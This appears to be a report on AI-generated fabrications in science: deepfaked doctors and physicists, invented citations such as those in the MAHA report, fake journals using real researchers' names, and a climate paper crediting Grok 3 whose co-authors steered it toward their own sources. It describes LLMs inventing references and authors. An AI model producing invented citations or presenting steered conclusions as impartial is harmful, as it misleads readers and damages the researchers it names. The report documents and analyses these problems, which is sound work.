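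Some channels mix the real with the invented. Whitmore's name resembles that of a doctor at a well-known university, and viewers have defended the channel in the comments because they found the real woman in a web search. Sumter at first thought the resemblance was a deliberate trick. He then asked ChatGPT 100 times for a convincing name for such a character, and the name was "Dr Claire Whitmore" in 7% of the replies. The resemblance may therefore be a coincidence, but it is just as much of a nuisance to the real doctor.

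Others deliberately use real names. Science Feedback found French-language YouTube channels that sometimes use the names of genuine doctors. It also found TikTok accounts that impersonate Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*. One of the fakes wore a cap with the podcast's logo. In other videos, the person is invented but the employer is real. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes videos in which supposed doctors from Guy's and St Thomas', a large hospital trust in London, lose weight using a patch. The trust said it had no clinicians by those names, and a sign in one video misspelled the name of a hospital wing.

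It is unclear how common this is. Hallam, a British marketing agency, examined 1,198 videos and found AI-generated content in 40% of TikTok's most-viewed health videos and in 84% of those returned by a search for "health tips". According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, TikTok replied that the agency had commercial interests and that the findings did not reflect its platform. Hallam's figures cover AI-generated content of every kind, so they do not measure how many videos contain a fake doctor.

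### Three physicists and a comet

In July 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. NASA and most astronomers regard it as a comet. It gives off water vapour and is rich in carbon dioxide. Avi Loeb, an astrophysicist at Harvard, has argued that some of its features, such as a path close to the plane in which the planets orbit, leave open the possibility that someone built it. Public interest and the number of fake videos of physicists both grew as the comet approached its closest point to the Sun at the end of October.

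Synthetic videos of Michio Kaku, an American theoretical physicist and popular author, showed him saying that the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS came from another galaxy and that NASA had "classified its true origin". In some, the object was beaming energy to Mars and the Sun. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI the Real Threat?*, Kaku's real interview contained nothing about aliens or government secrecy. The script was also bad physics, since interstellar objects come from other star systems and there is no reason to think this one came from another galaxy. On 9 November, *Kaku on Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2025), on Kaku's website, called the object an interstellar comet that people consider mysterious because of its unusual characteristics, and directed readers to a television interview meant to correct the record.

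Brian Cox, a British physicist and television presenter, complained of deepfakes in which he too seemed to say that the comet was an alien spacecraft. On 28 October he and Kaku criticised the platforms on X. Kaku asked YouTube and TikTok to respond faster to takedown requests. Cox wrote of YouTube: "We keep telling them and they are bloody slow." TikTok said it was removing the videos for breaking its misinformation rules, and YouTube reportedly took down several.

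The fakes of Loeb were subtler because he takes the idea of an alien craft seriously. He has speculated that 3I/ATLAS could be technological while accepting that it may well be natural. Most astronomers think he gives the first possibility far too much weight, and IBTimes UK traces some of the conspiracy theories to a controversial paper that raised it. Tangermann reported in *Someone Used AI to Make a Fake Avi Loeb on YouTube* that, from 24 November, a YouTube channel called "Dr. Avi Loeb" posted videos of him with titles such as "3I/ATLAS Is a PROBE — New Data Leaves No Doubt". The videos kept his subject, his voice and his reputation for unorthodox ideas, but removed the doubt that makes up much of his real view and that he shares, to some degree, with his critics.

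The fake Loeb is harder to check than the fake Cox. A viewer who looks up Cox finds him complaining about the videos, while one who looks up Loeb finds years of articles about possible alien technology, which make the video seem genuine. The fake also harms Loeb because a scientist who defends a minority view depends on people noticing how carefully he qualifies it, and astronomers who already think he is reckless would easily believe he had dropped the caveats.

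Loeb said that hundreds of fans wrote to him about the channel within two weeks. Some had noticed that the clock behind him never moved. Others, he wrote, noticed that the man in the videos didn't have his recent facial injury. These fans followed him closely, but someone else evidently missed the signs, because one of the videos ended up in a report about his research.

After Loeb and his fans had filed dozens of complaints, YouTube removed the channel for impersonation and for synthetic content meant to mislead. IBTimes UK's *YouTube Takes Down AI-Generated 3I/ATLAS Channel To Fight Misinformation* describes the response as quick, but Tangermann's earlier account, written while the channel was still up, quotes Loeb saying the company had not taken responsibility. The channel impersonated him for at least about two weeks while the comet was constantly in the news, and its operator probably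 could not have expected it to last much longer.

### What the platforms removed

The table lists how platforms dealt with other fakes that victims, journalists or fact-checkers brought to their attention.

| Platform | What people reported | What the platform did | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Deepfakes of four academics at US universities | Removed them after Full Fact got in touch | Full Fact |
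| TikTok | 18 accounts that posted videos of synthetic doctors | Removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule | Science Feedback |
| YouTube | An account with many apparent deepfakes of health experts | Labelled the videos as altered or synthetic | Full Fact |
| YouTube | The Senior Secrets channel | Removed it after Jarry's research | Jarry, in *How AI videos are deceiving Canadians with medical misinformation* |
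| Facebook and Instagram | Accounts with apparent deepfakes of Mosley and others | Took no visible action by 5 December 2025 | Full Fact |
| X | Accounts that linked to Wellness Nest and posted apparent deepfakes | Had not replied by the same date | Full Fact |
| Facebook | The paid advertisement with Perumal | Offered a form that required the address of a post, which the advertisement did not have | SmarterArticles |

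TikTok and YouTube usually acted once a journalist or fact-checker asked, which does little to help doctors whose cases get no press attention. These cases probably make the platforms look worse than they are, because people tend to go to the press after an ordinary complaint has failed, and journalists rarely cover fakes that are removed quickly.

TikTok told Science Feedback that it had found 99.3% of the content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. That figure covers only removed content, so it doesn't show how much TikTok missed. Science Feedback found the 18 accounts within a few hours, starting from a search for "doctor advice", and most of them had several hundred thousand followers.

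Sumter found that 41% of the 68 channels with more than a million views in his collection had no AI label or had managed to turn it off. He also noted that YouTube's stricter enforcement seemed to be catching legitimate channels by mistake, so a platform that removed suspect videos faster would probably remove more genuine ones too.

Taking down a video does little harm to the operator. Accounts that platforms closed for impersonation have reappeared within the hour, according to The Next Web, and making another video costs next to nothing. The American Medical Association wants legislators to require platforms to remove impersonations faster, Axios reported. Software that searches new uploads for a registered face might help more, since victims would no longer have to find every copy themselves.

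### Sales, views and persuasion

The maker of the Taylor-Robinson videos seems to have wanted to sell something, which requires viewers to trust the doctor long enough to pay. Sellers also gain from choosing common, long-lasting complaints that are hard to treat. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* lists diabetes, obesity, menopause and joint pain among the favourite subjects, and suggests that stigma, waiting lists and disappointment with ordinary treatment make people with these conditions easier to reach.

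The fake Loeb channel was apparently set up to attract views. Before it impersonated Loeb, it posted videos in Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, in which a man in a lab coat called "Dr Ricardo Reyes" recommended natural treatments for diabetes. Someone trying to persuade people about alien probes would be unlikely to start with diabetes videos. Tangermann estimated that the channel's 1.4 million views could have earned between $14,000 and $42,000, assuming YouTube paid one to three cents a view. The view count presumably includes the earlier health videos, and it is not publicly known whether the channel earned anything.

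Sumter gives similar figures. He estimates that medical videos on YouTube earn up to $10 to $20 per thousand views. At that rate, the Whitmore channel's seven million views in its first six months would have earned $70,000 to $140,000. The channel also sold an $89 e-book that told readers with signs of heart failure to turn immediately to a chapter that did not exist.

Most of the TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found sold nothing. TikTok pays creators through a programme that requires at least 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days and videos longer than a minute. Several of the accounts had many times the required followers, and all the videos that Science Feedback examined were long enough. Operators can also sell an account with a large following to someone who wants to run a scam or a political campaign.

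A channel funded by advertising earns as much from a curious viewer who believes none of a fake Loeb video as from one who is convinced, so the maker has little reason to make the claims plausible. This also explains why one operator can move from diabetes to comets, since the subject only has to be popular. Shryock (2026) noted in *AI is impersonating doctors* that some criminals use a doctor's cloned voice in scam calls instead of seeking an audience.

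Loeb suggested misinformation as a second possible motive for his impersonator. None of these investigations found a maker who wanted mainly to change people's minds, though such a person would be the hardest to find because there would be no payments to trace. But changing minds is often part of the sales method, because viewers who distrust their doctor have a reason to come back to the channel. In one video, the narrator on Senior Secrets said most doctors would not mention a remedy because there was no money in it. Sumter found that a 44-minute video on the Whitmore channel spent nearly 17 minutes on invented patients, who died or suffered if they followed their own doctor's advice and recovered if they followed Whitmore's.

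Several of these cases have little to do with scientific controversy. Researchers were not arguing about thermometer leg, and the fake Taylor-Robinson only made a sales pitch sound scientific. The advertisements against metformin did contradict medical opinion, but there was no serious dispute about whether the drug kills patients, so the forgers invented one. Scientists did disagree about 3I/ATLAS, though Loeb was nearly alone on one side, and the disagreement fascinated much of the public. The fakes of Kaku and Cox made it look as though leading physicists agreed with him and went further.

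The Whitmore video, which had 1.1 million views, came closest to a question that doctors still debate. It argued that high blood pressure is good for older people, and specialists do disagree about how far to lower it in patients who are very old or frail. The video cited four studies, three of which do not exist. The fourth, a trial of nearly 10,000 people called SPRINT, contradicts the video's argument, which its makers apparently did not notice. It found that aiming for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 120 instead of 140 cut deaths among people over 75 by about a third. An honest case for gentler treatment would have to explain why that result might not apply to the frailest patients.

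## How do invented studies and papers end up under the names of real researchers?

Usually a writer has pasted LLM-generated references into a document without checking them, or the publisher of a worthless journal has put well-known names on machine-written papers to make the journal look respectable. Neither has anything against the researchers, who often find out late, from a colleague or a reporter.

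### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025, a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 73-page report on chronic illness in children, often called the MAHA report. According to Freedman's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist*, the report cited 522 studies, and Kennedy called the science "gold standard". A week after the report came out, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the sources appeared not to exist.

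The MAHA report cited a study of adolescents' mental health in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics* and named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as its first author. The cited issue contains no such study, and the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that should lead to the paper, did not work. Keyes has done research on the subject, but she told NOTUS that this was "not a real paper that I or my colleagues were involved with". Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, denied writing the paper on overprescribed asthma drugs that the report attributed to him, or ever working with his supposed co-authors. When the reporters searched Google for the paper's exact title, the only result was the MAHA report. M. B. Shah, the supposed first author of a study on drug advertising and attention deficit disorder, does not seem to be a researcher in that field.

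White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues". Those may explain many of the report's other mistakes, since NOTUS also found dozens of broken links, wrong issue numbers and missing or incorrect authors. But a formatting error garbles a reference to a real paper, and nobody produced real papers to match these seven citations, all of which the administration removed.

An LLM very likely wrote the nonexistent references in the MAHA report, although the administration has not confirmed it. Leavitt referred a question about AI to the health department, which did not reply to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact's *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) cites a Washington Post finding that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a string that users have seen in ChatGPT's output. This is good evidence that someone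 copied references from ChatGPT, but it does not show that the references containing that string were the nonexistent ones.

The evidence that a model invented the missing studies is less direct. Their references had the right format, respected journals and realistic DOIs. Keyes and Farber work on the subjects of the papers credited to them, as one would expect if a model had predicted a likely author for each topic. A person could invent such references by hand, but would have little reason to do so in a document that reporters were certain to read. The seven missing studies make up 1.3% of the 522 references, well below LLMs' error rates in tests, so most of the references probably came from another source or from a model that could search the web.

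The corrected version replaced the false references with sources that supported its claims, and it weakened some of the claims. The original had said that 20 to 25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms. The new source, a report by the health research organisation KFF, gave 21%, so the original figure was about right even though its reference was false. The asthma section no longer includes the estimate that 25 to 40% of mild cases were overprescribed, and now mentions only "evidence of overprescription". The section on drug advertising now relies on a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001. Someone seems to have started with the claims and then looked for sources to fit them. NOTUS later reported that the updated version contained new errors.

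The MAHA report also misdescribed real studies. It cited a review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but Joanne McKenzie, a statistician who worked on it, said the review had not looked at therapy. Mariana Figueiro said the report presented her study of college students as a study of children and named the wrong journal. Tuquero quotes the AI researcher Oren Etzioni as saying that LLMs make this kind of mistake. People make it too, especially when they want a particular answer, so these errors are weak evidence that AI was used.

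Citations of nonexistent papers are easy to confuse with misdescriptions of real ones. Tuquero counted four nonexistent papers and three misdescribed ones among the seven, while NOTUS counted seven nonexistent sources and listed the misdescribed studies separately. The removal of seven references supports the NOTUS count.

Like the MAHA report, a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained fake references. Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn scientific papers, found at least 14 of them.

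### Journals that publish under borrowed names

Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, learned that an article had been falsely published under his name when a colleague asked him to summarise it for a newsletter. "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" had appeared in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* in December 2023, with his university listed and a valid DOI.

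For *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles. The one under his name listed real references but did not cite them in the text, so he used a script to count the brackets that usually mark citations in each article. He then read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and ten with the most. At least 48 of the 53 appeared to be mostly AI-generated, and the other five showed signs of human involvement. All ten high-citation articles seemed to be human work. He also ran five articles from each group through Turnitin, which estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. The low-citation articles scored 82% or more, and the high-citation articles scored below 20%.

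Spinellis chose the articles most likely to be machine-written, so 48 out of 53 is not an estimate for the whole journal. He did not examine the 157 articles in between.

He divides the journal's articles into three types: machine-written articles under the names of people who had nothing to do with them, machine-written articles that their named authors did publish, and human-written articles by their real authors. The first five articles in the journal's first issue were all falsely attributed to professors, and the last such article appeared when the journal had published 52 of its 220 articles. Dominy (2026), in *Identity Theft in Academia*, calls false authorship the predominant type, but by these figures it accounts for less than a quarter of the total.

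The timing supports Spinellis's explanation that the journal used famous universities to gain credibility. It charges authors $500 per article, and few people would pay to appear in an empty journal. The journal used the names of researchers at places such as Berkeley and Penn State who had no need of such a publication, and two of them had died years earlier. Many of the contact addresses were wrong, probably so that readers could not reach the supposed authors. The later articles had mostly working addresses, and 78 of the 220 contact emails belonged to Indonesian universities.

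An article like this takes minutes to make. Spinellis gave ChatGPT two prompts totaling 67 words and got 1,900 words on one of the journal's topics. Removing such an article is harder. After he complained publicly, the journal's website went offline and later returned with only his article missing. A copy on Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, was still the top Google Scholar result for "Spinellis business". If a publisher formally retracts such a paper, the retraction also appears under the name of the person who never wrote it. Spinellis thinks his reputation protects him, but that a young academic applying to a department that does not know them might not have that protection.

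In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol, one of the most cited researchers in medicine, found his name on a paper about AI in digital health. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others*, five of the six listed authors had never seen the paper, and the reporters could not find anyone matching the sixth. The journal's publisher claimed to be British but does not appear in the UK business registry, and its homepage looked like Springer Nature's, a major scientific publisher. The website stopped loading within hours of Topol's post about the paper.

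Topol's fame helped get the paper removed, but it also harmed two other people. His post, reprinted in Telecare Aware's *Even famous doctors have their identity stolen*, named the journal's three listed editors and called on people to report them. Dominy found that two of them, Zarnie Khadjesari and Angelo Rossi-Mori, had also been impersonated. Khadjesari had to defend herself on social media after Topol in effect accused her of fraud before more than a million followers.

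A larger scheme came to light in November 2026, when Google Scholar alerted Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, to a new paper under his name. He had not written it, though the subject was close to his own research. Times Higher Education investigated and found three related journals, two of them with nearly identical names. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that one journal had published dozens of papers under the names of prominent academics, including the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and Stuart Russell. All three journals' websites were created in 2026 but offered back issues from years earlier.

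Said complained to the journal's domain registrar, which told him that the article was gone, but someone had only replaced his name with another. Two days later the name changed again. The publisher evidently cared little about the text as long as it carried a name. Manning said he had seen two other fake papers under his name in other journals, one of them in clinical medicine, although he works on natural language processing. 机器之心 also mentions a network of fake journals that NBC News described in May 2026. The network had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under the names of professors at leading universities.

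These journals sell publication and use the borrowed names as advertising. Said worries that a new doctoral student will see his name and assume that the journal is safe. Reese Richardson, a bioinformatician who tracks such publishers, thinks they want to look legitimate, and Dominy says they target unscrupulous scientists. The names could attract both groups, since an honest student may be fooled and a dishonest author may know what the journal is but still want it to look respectable to a hiring committee. Both are looking at the list of authors, which would explain why nobody tries to make the papers good.

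### Elena Vasquez and other invented researchers

Some forgers use an invented name instead of a real researcher's. If they ask an LLM for one, it tends to give the same few names, as Sumter found with "Dr Claire Whitmore". Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, gave 20 models 30 short prompts each, such as a request for a brief biography of a fictional marine biologist, and counted the names. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, produced "Elena Vasquez" about two thirds of the time. When the prompt asked for two people, 23% of its answers paired her with "Marcus Chen". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time.

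The three newest Claude models in the test used the name in 6 to 23% of answers. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the drop as a sign that the developer suppressed the name on purpose, but a change in the training data could also have caused it.

They then looked for these people in scholarly databases. Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives a DOI to anything a user uploads. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that have no registered publisher and found 1,655 papers dated between 2020 and 2023. The organisation that registers Zenodo's DOIs records when each one was actually registered, and for 99% of the papers this was March or April 2026. That is about 25 papers a day for two months, so the uploads were almost certainly automated.

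The most frequent author name was Elena Vasquez, which appeared on 77 papers, under 5% of the total. The other common names, such as "Liam Chen", did not stand out in the tests of the models. The main evidence that the papers are fake is therefore the missing journals and the false dates. Brzozowski and Chung accept that some names they classed as invented may belong to real researchers, and there are real people called Elena Vasquez.

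Nobody has said who uploaded the papers or why. The two journals have working websites, and one displays the registration number of a real Chinese journal. Papers with valid DOIs would make those websites look older and more credible, much as the back issues did for the journals that used Said's name. By May 2026 Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 papers, so they had probably done little harm yet.

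Papers by invented authors can also benefit real researchers. The Scientist reports on a set of preprints, papers posted online before peer review, that someone had copied from genuine articles, reworded and attributed to nonexistent people. The preprints' reference lists seem designed to raise the citation counts of the works they cite, which can help a researcher's career.

The same names appear outside academic work. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes a company called Research Gold that sold supposedly human medical research and listed Elena Vasquez as its founder. It also mentions a false rumour about a nurse killed by US border agents, which cited an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez". A familiar default name is a useful warning sign but not proof, and it will become less useful as models change.

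### How many published papers cite studies that do not exist

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models. His team checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They found 4,046 references to studies that do not exist, in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

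Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They looked up every title and counted those they could not find. Some references always fail this check because the source is obscure or the software misreads it, but the share that failed was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attribute any excess over that level since then to LLMs. In August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives would have gained 146,932 false references in 2025.

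Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 false references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented study may well lack one. They also measured how often a flagged reference was false but not how many false ones they missed. Their count is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues may have overcounted if anything besides LLMs made references harder to match after 2022, though they filtered out non-academic sources. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. Both teams saw the steepest rise begin in mid-2024.

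Other audits cover computing, where researchers adopted LLMs early. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, checked papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked three language processing conferences in *HalluCitation Matters*. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on teaching computing.

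| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, in The Decoder | 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | At least 100 false references in 51 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at three conferences in 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers with at least one, half of them at the latest conference |
| *GhostCite* | 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, 2020 to 2025 | 2,530 references flagged as possibly false |
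| *Testing Our Foundations* | Papers on computing education up to April 2026 | 30 false references in 14 papers; at the main US conference, 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 |

About one NeurIPS paper in 95 was affected, a higher rate than in biomedicine, but the figure comes from a company that sells detection software and has an interest in finding problems. Auditors can also mistake errors in their own checks for hallucinations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced, because PDF-reading software had garbled genuine references so that they looked invented. Zhao and colleagues' method accounts for such errors as long as they stay at the same level from year to year.

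Most of the false references were probably accidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the vast majority of affected biomedical articles had only one or two false references out of several dozen. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mostly from papers where under a tenth of the references were untraceable. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to include them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company that sells ready-made papers could also leave one or two false references in each, and Topaz's team said it could not determine the cause.

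When invented references credit real researchers, they tend to credit well-known ones. Zhao and colleagues found that author names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in genuine references to match a real researcher's profile. The researchers who did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable genuine references. This fits the expectation that a model will fabricate most readily about scientists whose names it has learned.

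A false reference can begin to look real once it is in print. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite even when it has no copy of them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. A careful reader who looks up the title may find an entry and stop checking. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026) describes a lecturer who asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a copy of a 2023 paper on online learning to give his students. They often write together, but they had not written that paper.

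### What journals, conferences and preprint servers do about it

When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The team wants publishers to check references automatically at submission and to screen what they have already published. In a 2026 news investigation, Nature estimated that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid AI-generated references, and found that several publishers were trying out screening tools or building their own.

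The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted an article on AI in the drug industry after finding that its author, a high school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student*. The retraction corrects the journal's record, but the people falsely cited may never hear of it. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* took the unusual step of writing to people who had been falsely cited. One was Sarah Richardson, who had seen invented references in her students' work but was surprised to find her own name in one, Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports.

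After GPTZero found 50 false references in papers under review for ICLR, another large AI conference, the organisers hired the company to check future submissions, GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026). NeurIPS gave a milder explanation for the errors in its own papers, saying that authors may have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. That would be careless but not dishonest, and the citing paper's argument could still be sound. Rejecting every such submission would punish some good research, though an author who did not check the reference may not have checked other things either.

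arXiv has gone further and now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work, 404 Media reports. Its moderators already stop some of it. Among 30,981 manuscripts they had rejected, Zhao and colleagues found about 4.5 times the rate of false references in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the false references submitted to arXiv get through, because moderators do not routinely check reference lists.

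Peer review does not seem to catch many fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions. Some were probably genuine but obscure sources, which the authors had no reason to remove, so the figure overstates how many fakes survive.

Reference checks don't detect false authorship, because a paper published under a false name may still have an accurate list of sources. The remedy is to verify authors' identities. Many researchers have an ORCID, a personal number that links them to their papers, but anyone can register one. Spinellis proposes that ORCID confirm each person's identity and that a DOI carry a researcher's name only if that researcher has approved it. Dominy describes a new registry, opensci.id, that aims to link verified researchers to their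 institutions and publications, which would let journals check the names on a manuscript against a list of real people. One of its developers works for JMIR Publications, which also published Dominy's article.

An honest journal could use such a registry to catch an impostor, but the journals that used Said's and Topol's names did the impersonating themselves and would ignore it. Only the services that issue DOIs or list papers in search results could enforce it, by refusing any paper whose authors had not confirmed it. That would also shut out many small, legitimate journals that could not afford the checks. Manning made a simpler request, asking Google Scholar to stop indexing the fake journals.

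## What has been fabricated in the climate debate?

Almost all the documented fabrications in the climate debate are text. In the best-known case, a paper lists a chatbot as its first author, and the human co-authors presented the chatbot as impartial. The journals that used Eric Topol's and Alan Said's names, by contrast, wanted famous authors. A news site has also quoted a survey by a nonexistent institute, in an article by a nonexistent climate specialist. Deepfakes of climate scientists are much harder to find than deepfakes of doctors and physicists.

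### The David Ho quotation

In July 2025 the Australian science magazine *Cosmos* attributed a quotation to David Ho, an oceanographer at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. The quotation may be synthetic, but it is unclear where the words came from or whether AI was involved. CSIRO, the Australian national science agency, which took over the magazine in 2024, does not seem to have commented on it.

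A year earlier, in July 2024, *Cosmos* had published six articles written with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to AFP's *Australian science magazine slammed over AI-generated articles* (2024). It labelled them as AI-generated, but experts said they contained mistakes or oversimplified the science. CSIRO's *Statement on Cosmos magazine* (2024) says the project began under the previous owner, who had won a grant for it. CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO reveals controversial AI project at Cosmos now on hold* (2024) reported that CSIRO had paused the trial by late August. The earlier trial does not show that a model wrote the Ho quotation. CSIRO may no longer have been in charge when the quotation appeared, because its deal to publish the magazine was for one year from June 2024.

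Ho is easy to misquote because he studies a technology that he doubts. He works on marine carbon removal, which means getting the ocean to absorb more carbon dioxide, for example by adding alkaline material to seawater. e-mc2.gr's *A drop in the ocean*, a copy of a Guardian article from June 2025, quotes him on companies that sell credits for this. "It makes sense that these companies have to sell credits to survive", he says, but he adds that they cannot prove that what they do is effective and calls this a big problem. A summary that kept only the first half would make him seem to support the companies.

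His position has since hardened. In *Startups overhyped marine carbon dioxide removal* (2026), Ho predicts that none of today's startups will be removing carbon in 50 years, and argues that governments should fund and lead the work. He is also a lead author of a forthcoming report on carbon removal methods by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A false quotation from him in favour of the technology would therefore carry some weight, and a reader who looked him up would find that he works in the field.

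### A paper with a chatbot as its first author

On 18 March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published "A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis". The paper argued that natural causes explain global warming better than human emissions do, and that the evidence contradicts the IPCC's models. Its first author was Grok 3 beta, an LLM from Elon Musk's company xAI. Robert Malone, known for his contrarian views on Covid, promoted the paper in a blog post, writing that it showed "the climate scam is over". The post drew more than a million views on X, according to Jacob in the AFP fact-check *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*.

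Grok 3 had four human co-authors. Jonathan Cohler is a clarinettist with an undergraduate degree in physics. David Legates is a former geography professor at the University of Delaware who has long questioned climate science. Willie Soon is an astrophysicist who has received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry. Mother Jones' *A Clarinetist, a High School Student, and Some Climate Deniers* identifies the fourth, Franklin Soon, as a high school student, but Acquier and Cossey's *Flooding the academic zone with shit* (2025) describes one of the four as a high school teacher.

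Acquier and Cossey, of ESCP Business School, reprint the paper's statement on who did what. It says that Grok 3 wrote the whole manuscript, but that the co-authors noticed "critical oversights", including the omission of recent papers by Willie Soon and by the physicist Hermann Harde. The co-authors gave Grok 3 this evidence and had it revise its assessment. They also corrected numerous errors in the references. The statement says the final version "represents Grok 3's true belief at this point in time".

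Soon was a co-author, and Harde was the journal's editor-in-chief. The supposedly impartial AI author changed its assessment after Soon's team told it to consider work by Soon and by the editor who would decide whether to publish the paper.

If a user complains that an LLM's draft has ignored certain studies and supplies them, its next draft will probably use them. The statement presents the exchange as a sign of rigour, but the exchange also shows that Grok 3 had not relied on these papers until someone steered it towards them. How much its conclusion changed is unknown, because the paper came with datasets but no prompts, as the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik told AFP. The co-authors could have published the full conversation and asked the model the same question many times, without hints, to see how often it reached the same answer.

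Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher at the University of Maryland, pointed out that anyone could say "I didn't write this, the AI did, so this is unbiased" without having to prove it. Mark Neff, a professor of environmental sciences, objected that LLMs cannot reason and that the paper was therefore not research. His objection has become less convincing, but criticism of the paper does not depend on it, because a model that reasons well can still reach a bad conclusion from one-sided sources.

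The paper's case for natural causes rests partly on a study by Soon and colleagues of how the Sun's output has changed. Gavin Schmidt, NASA's top climate scientist, told AFP that the study relied on a single outlier among the reconstructions of the Sun's past output, by Hoyt and Schatten, and that a recent re-examination had found that reconstruction to be "completely made up". If he is right, the paper's solar argument fails, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Schmidt called the paper a "retread", and the science historian Naomi Oreskes said that AI was being used to make an old, false argument look new.

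The journal published the paper 12 days after submission, though peer review usually takes months. The paper thanks only "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief" for their edits and doesn't say what kind of review took place. Neither the journal nor its publisher appears to belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics, which sets standards for journals. The editor also had an interest in the result, since his own work was among the sources.

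On 23 March Grok's official account on X posted, "I didn't write the paper; my name was used without my involvement", and called the work scientifically unsound. The account generates its replies as any chatbot does, probably without access to the co-authors' sessions, so the post is poor evidence of what the model wrote there. It is also no better evidence of Grok's real opinion than the paper is. If anything, the two together show that the same product can be made to support either side.

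The false appearance is that an independent expert weighed the evidence and sided against the IPCC. Nobody impersonated a scientist, and the co-authors signed their names and disclosed that they had used AI. One of Goldman's ways to judge experts is to ask about their interests, and although a machine seems to have none, the people who chose its sources did.

### The "academic deepfake"

Acquier and Cossey call the Grok 3 paper an academic deepfake. They define the term as content, such as an article, book or website, made with generative AI to imitate academic work convincingly and intended to confuse or deceive an audience. This stretches the usual meaning of "deepfake".

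Acquier and Cossey draw on *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a few prominent scientists cast doubt on research into tobacco smoke, acid rain and climate change in order to delay regulation. One of them was Frederick Seitz, whose letter accompanied the Oregon Petition. Those scientists had real reputations, though often in other fields. Acquier and Cossey argue that AI now lets people without such reputations cast doubt through quantity.

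They argue that AI makes it easy to write a plausible paper, while refuting a false claim takes far more work than making it. This imbalance is known as Brandolini's law, after the Italian programmer who stated it in 2013. They add that readers have limited attention, so most will judge a paper by its appearance. A large number of such papers could mislead the public, and perhaps AI systems that draw on them, about how much scientists agree.

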